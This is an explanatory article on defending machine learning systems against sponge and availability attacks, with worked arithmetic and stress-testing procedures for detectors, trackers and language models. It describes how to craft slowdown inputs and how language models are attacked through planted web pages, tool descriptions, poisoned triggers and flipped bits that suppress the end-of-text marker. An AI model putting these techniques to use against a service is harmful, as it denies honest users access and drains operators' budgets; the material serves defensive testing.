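# Defences against sponge and availability attacks on machine learning systems

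## How availability attacks work and where the extra cost comes from

An availability attack on a machine learning system is an attempt to stop it from giving useful answers in time. An attacker can succeed by making a translation take six seconds instead of a moment, draining a phone's battery by lunchtime, or making a spam filter block so much real mail that its owner turns it off. The attacker does not need to steal anything or obtain a particular wrong answer.

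Security engineers usually sort attacks by the property they break. An attack on confidentiality exposes data or the inner workings of a model. An attack on integrity makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit. An attack on availability denies users access to the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same scheme, with "privacy" where older texts have "confidentiality". It defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference with other people's timely and reliable access to a system, so a correct answer that arrives late still counts as a failure.

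That definition covers two harms with little in common technically. A system can become too slow or too expensive to use while its answers stay right, or it can keep its usual speed but make too many mistakes to be useful. Attackers usually cause the second harm by tampering with the training data, which is called accuracy poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to attacks on worm detectors in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. In the spam case, researchers fed the filter training examples of spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter came to associate those words with spam and flagged more real messages. This is a loss of availability rather than integrity because the damage is indiscriminate, whereas an integrity attack targets specific inputs.

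Errors on that scale show up in the usual accuracy figures, but a slowdown often doesn't, because the answers may be unchanged. Somebody has to measure time, energy or money to notice it. In October 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued guidance on the consumption of tokens, the word fragments that language models take in and put out and that providers bill for. *AI代理人引發安全擔憂 國際網路安全局發布Token消耗指南* (吳, 2026) reports that the guidance covers "denial-of-wallet" attacks, in which an attacker sends complex or looping queries until the victim's token quota or budget runs out and legitimate services stop.

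### Flooding and sponge inputs

In the familiar denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends so many requests that the network links or servers run out of capacity, though each request can be trivial. The standard defences are therefore to count requests per user, reject oversized ones and buy spare capacity.

A sponge input, also called a sponge example, is a properly formed input of ordinary size that makes a model use unusually large amounts of time, energy or computation. The attack's effect is measured against ordinary inputs, meaning those from honest use. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare sponge inputs to older attacks that trigger an algorithm's worst case, such as a short piece of text that sends a program's pattern matching into an enormous search. A sponge input causes the slowdown inside the neural network, so filters at the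 edge of the computer network that count requests or check their size don't detect it.

Suppose a server handles one request at a time and an ordinary request takes 1 millisecond. In six seconds, it can answer 6,000 ordinary requests. One sponge input that takes six seconds uses the same amount of server time, but the rate limiter counts it as a single request. An attacker can also send sponge inputs in bulk.

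### Where cost depends on content

A sponge input can work only if two inputs of the same size can take different amounts of time or energy to process. A plain image classifier on an ordinary graphics processor allows almost no such variation, because the system scales every picture to the same dimensions and does the same arithmetic on each. Much of the variation in other systems comes from optimisations that reduce the work for typical inputs but leave the worst case in place, so attackers can look for inputs that trigger it.

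Some attacks raise energy use by reducing the number of zeros a network produces. Each artificial neuron outputs a number, called its activation, and a very common rule replaces every negative number with zero. Multiplying by zero is unnecessary, so some specialised chips skip it to save energy. An input that produces few zeros cancels this saving, and Gu and colleagues cite an analysis in which plain uniform images were enough. Standard graphics processors generally do not skip scattered zeros, so the attack has little effect on them.

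A multi-exit network computes a confidence score partway through and stops if the score is high enough, so an easy image passes through only a few layers. The attacker alters the image slightly to keep the score low, so that it passes through more layers. DeepSloth, one such attack, targeted a network split between a small device and a cloud server. It forced 96% of inputs from a standard image dataset on to the server and raised the average response time from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds.

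Object detectors, which draw boxes around objects such as cars and pedestrians, tend to propose several overlapping boxes for each object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. In its common form it compares boxes in pairs, so its work grows roughly with the square of the number of candidate boxes. The Groundswell attack added phantom objects to an image and raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000, which increases the number of possible pairs from about 5,000 to about 180 million. However, the total time per image rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. Running time also depends on how many boxes the software filters out beforehand and how well the hardware handles comparisons in parallel, and NMS is only one part of the computation.

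Language models give attackers much more room to add computation. They generate text one token at a time, running another pass through the network for each token, until they produce a marker that ends the text or reach a configured limit. An input that delays the marker causes more passes. Against translation models, the attack NMTSloth changed a single character or token and raised response time on a standard processor by 85% to 3,153%.

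When users share a queue, an attack can slow down other people's requests. Some systems answer easy inputs on the device and send uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud, where everyone's requests wait in the same queue. GateDrain, another attack in the survey by Gu and colleagues, altered images so that the device's confidence fell below the threshold for answering locally. With no increase in the total number of requests, the share of images sent to the cloud rose from 46.3% to 99.9%, which roughly doubled the cloud's load. In a case study where the cloud server was already near capacity, honest users' p99 latency (the response time that 99% of requests stay within) became more than ten times as long.

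In most of these cases, one stage of the system does more work as the number of boxes, tokens or waiting requests grows, and the attacker has found an input that increases that number.

### The 2021 sponge study

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sponge Examples*, investigated how much inputs of the same size could differ in the computing resources they use. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, regard that study as the first in deep-network research to take availability fully into account, after years of work on confidentiality and integrity.

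The search method imitated breeding. The team started with a pool of random sentences, measured the time or energy the model used to process each one, kept the tenth that used the most, spliced those together, changed some words at random and repeated the cycle. An attacker can do this just by timing the model's responses, without knowing how the model works inside, which makes it a black-box attack. In a white-box attack, where the attacker knows the model's structure and weights (its learned numbers), the team estimated the time or energy used by counting operations.

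A 15-character input to one English-to-German translation model used about 28 times the energy of a natural input on a graphics processor, and similar models used between 26 and 31 times as much. An English-to-French model reached only about 4 times. On a grammar-judging task, where the model returns a label instead of text, an input of the same length used 11% more energy and took no more time. The 30-fold increase that people quote from this study is near the top of the range measured on the team's own machines.

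Part of the extra computation comes from how language models split text into tokens. A common English vocabulary splits the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" into 4 tokens, or 7 if there is one typing mistake in the middle. The string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/", also 16 characters, becomes 16 tokens. Longer tokenized inputs and longer outputs compound each other's effect on computation. Even random strings take more computation than natural sentences, so an unsophisticated attacker can do some damage with them.

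The team then attacked Microsoft's Azure translator, a live commercial service whose internals they did not know. Inputs of just 50 characters raised the response time from an average of 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds and produced translations thousands of characters long. The experiments took around 200,000 paid queries, and the researchers reported their findings to Microsoft.

The attacks had little effect on image classifiers. The best ones raised energy use by 1 to 3% on a simulated chip that skips zeros, and on real graphics processors the differences were too small to observe reliably. A later study that Gu and colleagues cite also found increases of at most about 3% and could not reproduce the original results. The 2021 paper is therefore strong evidence about text generation but weak evidence about image classification. It argued that limiting the rate of requests was not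 enough, and proposed a cut-off on the energy used for each input.

More recent attacks target reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and agents, which call other software in a loop. *ReasoningBomb* (Suh and Xiao, 2026) used short, natural-looking prompts to make ten models produce an average of 18,759 tokens per response. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times by editing the text that describes a tool.

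### Routes of attack

The mechanism that increases computation is separate from the route an attacker uses to trigger it. For example, a language model can run for too long because of a crafted prompt, a planted web page, a tampered training set or a few changed bits in memory. The extra computation may look the same in every case, but the evidence of the attack is in different places.

| Route | What the attacker controls | Example | Where to look for evidence |
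|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input | A prompt, an image, or a scene in front of a camera | A prompt that delays the end-of-text marker | The request |
| Retrieved document | A web page, file or tool description that the system takes in while it works | Decoy puzzles in public text, with up to 46 times the overhead for a reasoning model | The fetched content |
| Poisoned training data | Some of the training examples or updates | A model that never ends its answer once a trigger phrase appears | The training data, and the finished model's behaviour |
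| Altered weights | The model's stored numbers | One to four flipped bits that suppress the end-of-text marker | The model file or memory, and the model's behaviour |

If an attacker sends the input directly, a filter can examine or clean it, and the slowdown ends when the attacker stops sending.

Attacks through retrieved documents are harder to deal with because the user is not the attacker, so a filter that checks only what users type will miss them. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. A third party plants text where the system will later fetch it, which often harms the user. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a short planted instruction to do a time-consuming task before answering.

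When training data is poisoned, the inputs a model later receives may look entirely ordinary. Sponge poisoning, for example, tampers with training so that the model uses more energy or time on every input while keeping about its usual accuracy, so cleaning the inputs doesn't help. Some attackers instead add a hidden trigger, so that the model uses extra energy or time only when the trigger appears, and tests with ordinary inputs alone miss the fault. Altered weights cause much the same problem, and if they were changed after training, even a clean training set doesn't rule out an attack.

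A limit on the model's work applies whichever route an attack takes. Gu and colleagues give the example of the flipped bits in the table, where the model may never produce its end-of-text marker but a token limit enforced from outside still stops it. A defender therefore has to consider the route when deciding where to look and the source of the extra work when deciding what to cap.

### The amplification factor

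To compare attacks, or to tell whether a defence has helped, one needs a number. The amplification factor is

$$\text{amplification factor} = \frac{\text{cost of the attack input}}{\text{median cost of comparable ordinary inputs}}$$

where the cost can be time, energy, tokens or some other count of work. Suppose five ordinary questions of similar length and kind produce answers of 180, 190, 200, 220 and 900 tokens. The median is 200. A sponge input that produces 4,000 tokens has an amplification factor of 4,000 / 200 = 20. Had we divided by the mean, which is 338, the result would have been just under 12, because one long but honest answer pulls the average up.

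"Comparable" means the same model, settings, hardware and load, with inputs of similar type and length. It is also wise to choose the comparison set before running the attack, so that the results cannot influence the choice.

The factor depends heavily on the unit, the baseline and the system's configuration. Groundswell multiplied the number of candidate boxes by about 188 but the running time by only 2.7, so a factor in one unit is a poor guide to the factor in another. A very small baseline makes the factor large. The Azure attack's factor of 6,000 comes from comparing six seconds with a baseline of 1 millisecond, and a baseline of 100 milliseconds would give a factor of 60. If the service in the example above stopped every answer at 1,000 tokens, no attack on it could exceed a factor of 5 in output tokens.

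Some published ratios measure something other than amplification. *ReasoningBomb* reported a ratio of 286.7, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the attacker's prompt. Gu and colleagues point out that the attack produced 6 to 7 times as many tokens as ordinary queries.

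## Deciding whether an attack would make your system fail

An amplification factor describes one component, but users wait for the whole system. If a stage that normally takes half a millisecond becomes ten times slower, the response arrives 4.5 milliseconds later and the user probably won't notice. The same slowdown in a stage that takes up most of the response time could make the service useless. To tell these cases apart, a defender needs to do some arithmetic with a few facts about the system that attack papers often leave out.

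### From one stage to the whole system

Gu and colleagues offer a simple model. Suppose a system normally takes a total time T, one stage accounts for a fraction f of it, and an attack makes that stage A times slower. The other stages still take (1 − f)T, while the attacked stage now takes AfT. Adding the two and dividing by T gives the end-to-end factor:

$$A_{e2e} = 1 + f(A - 1)$$

If the answer is due within a deadline D, the system misses it only if the new total exceeds D, which means

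$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

If a system normally takes 40 ms and has a deadline of 100 ms, it has 60 ms to spare. A stage that accounts for 10% of the normal time takes 4 ms. It can grow to 64 ms before the system is late, so an attack must make it take more than 16 times as long. A stage that accounts for 60% takes 24 ms and can grow to only 84 ms, or 3.5 times its normal time.

The model assumes that the stages run one after another and that the attack slows only one of them. If stages run in parallel, the attack has less effect on the total time. An attack that slows two stages at once can do more damage than either threshold suggests. Suppose NMS takes 4 of the 40 ms and the next stage takes 8 ms, so their thresholds are 16 and 8.5. If NMS takes 6 times as long and the next stage 7 times as long, neither crosses its threshold, but together they add 68 ms and the answer is late. It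 is therefore safer to add up the extra milliseconds across all stages that the same input can affect.

The shares also depend on the path an input takes through the system. AESOP, an attack on pipelines of several specialised models, multiplied the number of arithmetic operations by 117 when it targeted the most vulnerable single model and by 2,407 when it targeted the execution path. Measuring shares only on the usual path would not reveal this vulnerability.

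If a system has a deadline, its response time under attack matters more than the slowdown factor. DeepSloth raised the average response time to about 11 ms on both datasets tested. That was about 22 times the normal time on one dataset and 1.5 times on the other, where the normal time was 7.4 ms. The average response under attack would still meet a 20 ms deadline on both datasets.

### SlowTrack

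*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacks the camera software of self-driving cars. A detector in this software draws boxes around objects in each video frame, and a tracker matches the boxes to objects already being tracked. The tracker keeps an object on its list for some frames after the detector stops finding it, because a passing lorry may have hidden it only briefly.

The attack fills that list. It alters the video so that the detector reports phantom objects that match nothing on the list, and the tracker starts following them. The attack makes them reappear just before the tracker would drop them. If the detector passes on at most N boxes per frame and the tracker keeps lost objects for R frames, the list can grow to about R × N entries. With N = 300 and R = 30, the tracker may have to compare about 9,000 entries with up to 300 new boxes in every frame.

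Across four camera pipelines, two datasets and three graphics cards, the attack added an average of 453.8 times the normal running time to the tracking stage and 28.4 times to the whole pipeline, so the amplification factors were 454.8 and 29.4. The formula would give this difference if tracking normally took about 6% of the total time.

The individual results show that the slowdown in one stage can be a misleading guide to the slowdown of the whole pipeline. On the same driving videos and graphics card, tracking time rose by 2,261 times its normal value in the FairMOT pipeline and by 310 times in the SORT pipeline, but the time for the whole pipeline rose by about the same factor in both, 48 times for FairMOT and 49 for SORT.

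The team then fed the delays into Baidu Apollo, a full self-driving system, running in a simulator. In one scenario another vehicle changed lanes, and in the other the car approached a junction with a stop sign. The simulated car crashed in 95% of runs, compared with about 30% under two earlier attacks that targeted only the detector and none without an attack. Each combination of pipeline, scenario and attack had only 10 runs, so the rate for each is rough. The attack also requires full knowledge of the detector, and Ma and colleagues leave open whether it would work on a real road.

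### Ceilings, build-up, sharing and late answers

Four more conditions from the survey by Gu and colleagues can change the verdict.

Software usually limits the number of boxes or tokens that an attacker can create. If a stage that takes 10% of the time in the 40 ms system can never receive enough boxes to become more than 8 times slower, the total stays at or below 68 ms, however clever the attack. But a limit can be too high to help. NMTSloth found that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had an output limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation. A low limit may also replace the delay with another kind of failure. AESOP tested common protections such as limited buffers, and the pipeline either lost most of its throughput or discarded 96.7% of its data.

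Stages that carry information from one input to the next can turn a small effect into a large one. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles, SlowTrack increased the average number of objects in the tracker's list from 20.5 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 ms. The attack still worked when the software limited the detector to 500 boxes per frame, because that limit applies only to new boxes and the list keeps growing. A test that measures single frames will miss this growth. For such systems, the useful measurements are how many deadlines the system misses in a row and how long it takes to recover after the attack stops.

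When users share a service, the deadline applies to an honest user's full waiting time, including time in the queue. The GateDrain attack multiplied the p99 of that time by 2.3 to 12.8, depending on how requests arrived.

The harm also depends on how the system responds to a late answer. A car that keeps driving on old information may crash, while one that stops safely is only out of service. SlowTrack's crash rate is therefore specific to one driving system and its response to delay. A delay of several seconds may not matter for software that sorts holiday photos overnight.

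A single input can break a deadline, but a battery runs down over thousands of inputs, so the calculation for energy uses average consumption. If a fraction q of inputs are attacks and the model accounts for a share f of the device's energy, average consumption is multiplied by 1 + qf(A − 1). For example, if a sensor runs for 24 hours on one charge and spends 30% of its energy on the model, an attack that doubles the model's consumption on every input shortens the sensor's running time to about 18.5 hours. If only one input in ten is an attack, the sensor still lasts about 23.3 hours.

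### What EVADE tested

The formulas are only as accurate as the value of A, and most published values come from the attackers' own set-up. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, built a framework called EVADE to test whether attacks on object detectors still work under realistic conditions. They tested the four NMS attacks that had public code: Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges. According to Gu and colleagues, the study covered 15 models from the widely used YOLO family of detectors, 7 hardware platforms, 3 file formats for deployment and 3 image datasets. It also included models compressed to 8-bit numbers. They generated 114 datasets of attack images.

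The attacks transferred badly between models and datasets. Images built to slow down one YOLO version did not work on another version, or even on a larger or smaller model of the same version, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model the victim runs. Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges each use a single pattern meant to work on any image, but these patterns failed when the dataset changed, even from one set of driving images to another. Changing the file format did not stop the attacks, and Overload also survived compression to 8 bits.

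The team judged the delay by timing NMS on each platform with artificial boxes and comparing the results with application deadlines of 100 to 500 ms. On graphics processors, no attack could supply enough boxes to exceed those deadlines, because the detector limits how many it passes to NMS (25,000 in YOLOv5 and 8,000 in YOLOv8). On ordinary processors, attacks could reach a 2-second threshold with YOLOv5 but stayed under 500 ms with YOLOv8. The team calculated these results from separate timings rather than measuring every attack on every platform.

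The team also tried three defences. Without them, between 152 and 300 boxes remained after NMS when the detector was under attack.

| Defence | What it does | Boxes remaining under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lower detection limit | Keeps at most 10 boxes after NMS, instead of the default 300 | 6 to 8, against 5 for ordinary images |
| PDM-Pure | Uses an image-generating model to remove adversarial patterns before detection | 4 to 5 on three models, about the normal number |
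| JPEG compression | Discards fine detail, as many cameras do anyway | Near normal on YOLOv8n, except 55 under Overload; up to 64 on YOLOv12n |

These numbers look better than they are because they count the boxes that leave NMS, while the work NMS does depends on the boxes that enter it. The lower detection limit takes effect after NMS has finished, so it guaranteed a count of 10 or fewer, and that count doesn't measure how long NMS took. The limit is an emission cap, so it protects the next stage but doesn't reduce the work of NMS itself, as an admission cap would. If the next stage is a tracker with a growing list, even that protection is only partial.

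Counting output boxes is an especially poor test of *Phantom Sponges* (2022), which was designed to increase the number of candidates for NMS to process while preserving the image's real detections. If an attack adds 10,000 candidates and NMS removes them all, the output looks normal even though NMS has done the extra work. PDM-Pure and JPEG compression act before the detector, so they probably reduce the number of candidates, but EVADE did not measure this. It also did not test either defence against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it.

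The limit of 10 would also make the detector ignore real cars and pedestrians on a busy street. The team chose it to match the largest number of objects in individual pictures from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

EVADE's evidence on transfer is therefore stronger than its evidence on defences. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that NMS attacks "in their current form" are "just fantasy". That is fair for these four attacks against recent YOLO models on graphics processors, but too broad for someone who runs YOLOv5 on an ordinary processor, where they calculate that the delay could reach two seconds.

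### How practical is the threat?

*Overload* (2023) acknowledges that availability attacks may seem impractical but treats the question as out of scope. *TrackFlood* (2026), which attacks trackers behind detectors that do not use NMS, cites EVADE as a reason for measuring everything on the hardware the system would run on. It also reports modest and extreme attacks separately. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, the pipeline with one common tracker took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long and missed no 33 ms deadlines. With changes of up to 32 levels, the worst slowdown was 13.5 times and the system missed every deadline.

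Other experiments are harder to dismiss. *SlowPerception* (2024) used a projector to create phantom objects in a real scene, filmed from the viewpoint of a moving car. Processing the footage took an average of 2.5 seconds. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) attacked cars that use radio to share what their sensors pick up. On a test set-up with real vehicles, malicious messages pushed the processing time beyond 3 seconds per frame, and the attack succeeded every time. Its co-authors include Monteuuis and Petit, who called NMS attacks a fantasy, so their scepticism about that family of attacks doesn't extend to everything that can slow down a car's processing.

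Text services are easier to reach than cars. The 2021 sponge study slowed down Microsoft's live translator with ordinary paid queries, without placing anything in front of a camera. But there is no equivalent of EVADE for language models. Gu and colleagues point out that most results on language models come from a single research group and a single configuration, so it is unknown how many would hold up under independent testing.

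Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue more broadly, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, that most real applications have no immediate need for models trained to resist attack. Such training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and it usually makes the model less accurate on honest inputs. Their simplest calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. On that assumption, a robust model is worth using only if the accuracy it loses is less than the normal model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. If the normal model is right 95% of the time and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must lose less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy to be worth using.

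They make exceptions for attacks that are frequent or unusually costly. A bank can often recover money from an honest borrower who should not have received a loan, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

Their calculation is about wrong predictions, and it needs two changes to apply to slowdowns. A wrong prediction usually affects one case, while a sponge input can delay every request behind it in the queue, so one attack may do far more harm than one ordinary error. The defence may also take much less work, since an operator can limit the length of an answer without retraining the model. The argument is a good reason to put off expensive robust training until measurements show a need for it, but not to skip the measurements or run a public service without limits. Doing more is most justified where a late answer could injure someone, or where strangers can cheaply send inputs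 to a model that is expensive to run.

### Writing down deadlines, budgets and attackers

A defender can record the facts needed for a verdict in a page or two.

1. For each kind of answer, write down the deadline and what the system does when it passes. "The car brakes to a stop after 300 ms without a new frame" is useful, while "the system should respond quickly" is not.
2. Time ordinary inputs on the hardware that will run the system, and record the total and each stage's share. Include busy but honest inputs. If a crowded scene takes 70 ms instead of 40, only 30 ms remain before a 100 ms deadline, and a stage with a 10% share has to become only 5.3 times slower instead of 16.
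3. Calculate the threshold for each stage and compare it with the slowdown that existing ceilings allow. Add up the delays for stages that one input can slow down together. Mark any stage that keeps information between inputs or shares a queue.
4. Write down the energy and money budgets for the period they have to last, such as one battery charge or one billing month, along with normal consumption over that period.
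5. List who can reach the system and how. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a Microsoft guide, suggest asking which customers and partners have access, whether the operator can revoke it promptly, and who can contribute to the training data. The guide predates today's language model agents, so the list should also include anyone who can edit a web page or tool description that the system reads.
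6. For each possible attacker, note what they would gain, what an attempt would cost them and whether they could find out which model the system uses. The last point matters most for object detectors, because the attacks in EVADE worked only against the exact model they were built for.

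## Stress-testing a system with sponge inputs

To work out whether an attack would make a system miss its deadline, a defender needs to know how much the attack can slow each stage. Published figures come from other people's models and hardware, so the defender has to measure the slowdown on their own system. Shumailov and colleagues recommend testing routinely with sponge inputs, partly because inputs that require a great deal of computation can also occur by accident.

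1. Record what ordinary inputs cost, in total and at each stage, on the hardware that will run the system.
2. Generate inputs that cost as much as possible.
3. Replay those inputs alone, and then mixed with ordinary traffic.
4. Find the stage whose work grows.
5. Fix that stage, usually by limiting what enters it, and replay the same inputs. Then run the generator again, because it tuned the old inputs to the old system.
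6. Repeat the test after each change to the model, its settings, the software or the hardware.

The test should run on an isolated copy of the system with a spending limit. Experiments by Shumailov and colleagues heated graphics processors past the temperature at which the chips slow themselves down, and sometimes crashed the driver software.

### What to measure

Time alone is a poor record of a test because it changes with the machine, the temperature and whatever else is running. A count of work, such as tokens or boxes, is much easier to reproduce, but it has to measure the quantity that determines how much computation the stage does. For NMS, that is the number of boxes going in, whereas EVADE counted the boxes coming out.

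| System | Count of work |
|---|---|
| Language model | Tokens read and tokens generated, including hidden reasoning |
| Object detector with NMS | Candidate boxes entering NMS |
| Object tracker | Objects on the tracker's list and new boxes per frame |
| Multi-exit network | Layers run before the network stops |
| Image classifier on a chip that skips zeros | Non-zero activations |
| Spiking network | Pulses multiplied by the connections each one crosses |

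The last row comes from *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026). Neurons in a spiking network exchange brief on-off pulses, and the low-power chips built for such networks use energy mainly when a pulse crosses a connection. The attack altered each input separately and increased the number of crossings by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, while the predicted class stayed the same for at least 98% of inputs. It also aims to keep decision time about the same, so a tester who checked only accuracy and speed could pass a device whose battery was draining much faster. Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated the energy figures by multiplying the number of crossings by a published value for energy per operation.

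Gu and colleagues also tried a single fixed pattern that an attacker could add to every input. It multiplied the work by only 1.09 to 1.24. They point out that the network with the smallest ratio, 1.09, had the largest absolute increase in energy use, because it used the most energy without the attack. At one input per second, the extra energy would be about 25.5 kilojoules a year, roughly half of what a phone battery holds. A test report should therefore give the absolute increase alongside the amplification factor.

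For a shared service, the most important figures are honest users' response times during the attack. The median (p50) describes a typical wait, while p95 and p99 describe the slowest requests, where queueing usually appears first. The tester should also record the share of answers that miss the deadline, the longest run of consecutive misses, the size of the queue when the attack stops and the recovery time. Gu and colleagues advise reporting the rise in missed deadlines in percentage points. A well-built system misses almost none in normal use, so a ratio would mean dividing by a number close to zero.

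### Searching with a genetic algorithm

In their 2021 sponge study, Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find sponge inputs. The algorithm needs only a way to measure the time or energy each input takes, so it works on almost any system. They usually started with 1,000 random inputs and in each round bred new ones from the tenth that took the most time or energy, adding small random changes. They made new sentences by joining the left part of one parent to the right part of another, sometimes swapping the two parts. They made new images by taking some pixels from each parent at random.

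The team adjusted the search for images. An image classifier needs little computation to process random noise, so too much random change brought the computation back down. The team therefore limited the changes to 1% of the pixels. They also kept images from at least 20 classes in the pool so that the images didn't all become alike.

Almost all the text searches levelled off within 100 rounds, and larger pools of candidate inputs helped only slightly, so a first test can be small. Energy was a steadier score than time, which varied with the state of the hardware. Counting the operations the model performs on each input usually gives a defender a better score than either, though an outside attacker may be unable to see that count.

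### Gradient search and uniform images

If the tester has the model's weights, calculus can replace much of the trial and error. The gradient of a score shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower it. Shumailov and colleagues used a standard optimisation method, L-BFGS, to find images that maximise

$$\sum_{l} \lVert a_l \rVert_2$$

where $a_l$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ and the double bars denote its length as a vector. The aim is to leave fewer zeros for the chip to skip. The score uses the size of the activations because the number of non-zero ones changes in jumps, which gives the search no slope to follow. The method doesn't carry over directly to text, since a word cannot change by a small amount.

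The score that guides the search depends on the system. For a multi-exit network, the search should look for inputs that lower the confidence at each exit, and for a detector, inputs that raise the number of candidate boxes. When the internals are hidden, a tester can train a second model to predict energy use and search for inputs that raise its prediction, as EREBA does.

Sponge inputs for image classifiers can be generated with much less computation. In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, Müller and Quiring (2024) noticed that the images from both searches had large areas of a single colour, and worked out why these areas increase energy use.

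The first layers of these networks apply small filters that respond to patterns such as edges. A flat image contains no patterns, so the responses bunch closely around zero. The next step, batch normalisation, rescales and shifts the responses using numbers fixed during training. After that, the network replaces negative values with zero. A response x therefore stays non-zero if it is greater than the threshold

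$$\theta = \hat{\mu} - \frac{\beta\sqrt{\hat{\sigma} + \epsilon}}{\gamma}$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the average and variance recorded in training, β and γ are the learned shift and scale (with γ positive), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Müller and Quiring found that this threshold is more often negative than positive in common networks. Suppose it is −0.1. If a flat image produces responses between −0.05 and 0.05, all of them stay non-zero. If a detailed image produces responses spread evenly between −2 and 2, nearly half become zero.

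The tester makes such an image by drawing every pixel from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels out of 255, and tries a few average brightnesses to find which takes the most computation. The slight noise makes each image different, so a filter for repeated inputs won't catch them. Alternatively, the tester can run a large collection of ordinary photographs through the model and keep those that produce the most non-zero activations.

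Müller and Quiring compared the methods on seven image classifiers. The genetic algorithm took 25 to 106 minutes per image, and gradient search took 23 to 136 minutes. Picking the best 100 photographs took at most about 8 seconds per image, and generating uniform images took almost no time. On the ResNet-18 classifier, 59% of activations were non-zero for ordinary photographs, 67% for both searches and 71% for uniform images. Uniform images gave the highest share of non-zero activations on three of the seven classifiers and were at most 2.6 percentage points behind the best method on the rest. The images also worked on models other than the one they were made for.

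Uniform images are a sensible first test if the classifier runs on a chip that skips zeros. But Müller and Quiring measured activations, not energy. Their activation figures came close to those of the 2021 sponge study, but another team that measured energy could not reproduce that study's results, so only a measurement on the actual chip can show how much energy the images use. Müller and Quiring also caution that some other kind of image might work as well or better.

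### Over-generation benchmarks for language models

For language models, the usual aim is to find requests that produce far too many tokens. Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026), in *BenchOverflow*, tested nine models with nine kinds of plainly worded request, such as ones that ask for enormous lists or long step-by-step explanations, and used no automated search against the models. For each kind, they sent 100 prompts four times, with a limit of 5,000 output tokens, and did the same with 100 ordinary prompts from a public collection. They reported the share of answers that passed 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, which shows how often answers run very long. An average would hide this.

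Three of their findings affect how a defender should test. On four of the models, answers to the same prompt could vary in length by more than 1,000 tokens between runs, so one run per prompt is not enough. Some models refused a request and still wrote almost up to the limit, so a high refusal rate is no evidence of safety. The prompts that produced long answers also differed between models, even those from the same developer. Answer lengths had a correlation of around 0.7 between two Llama models but only 0.23 between Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which is a good reason to generate new tests after an upgrade.

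The limit also affects comparisons between models. On ordinary prompts, GPT-5 produced an average of 1,933 tokens and Claude Sonnet 310. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, GPT-5 could reach at most 2.6 times its average and Claude Sonnet 16 times. A low factor for GPT-5 would partly reflect its long ordinary answers.

Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, used two automatic methods to search for prompts that cause long outputs. One evolved short strings of English words, much like the genetic algorithm above. The other used reinforcement learning to train a small model, by trial and error, to write such prompts. The second method raised the average output of Llama-2-7B from 1,477 to 8,342 tokens, a 5.6-fold increase. It also worked on some other models, though Llama-2-13B-Chat never reached the token limit.

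Their results also show why a test needs a random control. They measured output as a multiple of the model's context window, the amount of text it is designed to handle at once. On Phi-3, the evolved prompts averaged 1.39 windows and random short strings averaged 0.51, so the search clearly helped. On DeepSeek-Coder, the averages were 0.49 and 0.50, so the search did no better than random strings. A tester who compared the evolved prompts only with ordinary instructions, which averaged 0.24, would have wrongly credited the search for the longer output.

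Manu and colleagues tested only fairly small open models, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested in each benchmark. The procedures are worth copying, but little can be inferred from the scores about a model released this year.

### Replaying the inputs

Replaying the expensive inputs on their own gives the amplification factor and shows where the work grows. The tester should log how many items enter and leave each stage and how long the stage takes, because the stage that produces the extra items may not be the one that slows down. For example, a detector may produce far too many boxes with almost no extra computation, and NMS then slows down processing them. In that case, the useful place to limit the number of boxes is between the detector and NMS.

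Mixing sponge inputs with ordinary traffic shows how they affect other users. Replacing some ordinary requests with sponge inputs, rather than adding to them, keeps the total constant, so none of the delay comes from extra requests. Several shares are worth trying, such as 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, because a queue can stay short up to a certain share and then grow without limit. Requests should arrive in the same pattern as real traffic, including its bursts. If the system carries information from one input to the next, as a tracker does, the tester has to replay whole sequences. The tester should keep measuring after the last sponge input until waiting times return to normal.

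### Mistakes in measurement

Shumailov and colleagues found that time and energy sometimes differed by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations. A tester who measured ordinary inputs on one server and sponge inputs on the other could mistake the difference between servers for the effect of an attack, or miss a real effect. Testers should run both kinds of input on the same machine, in random order.

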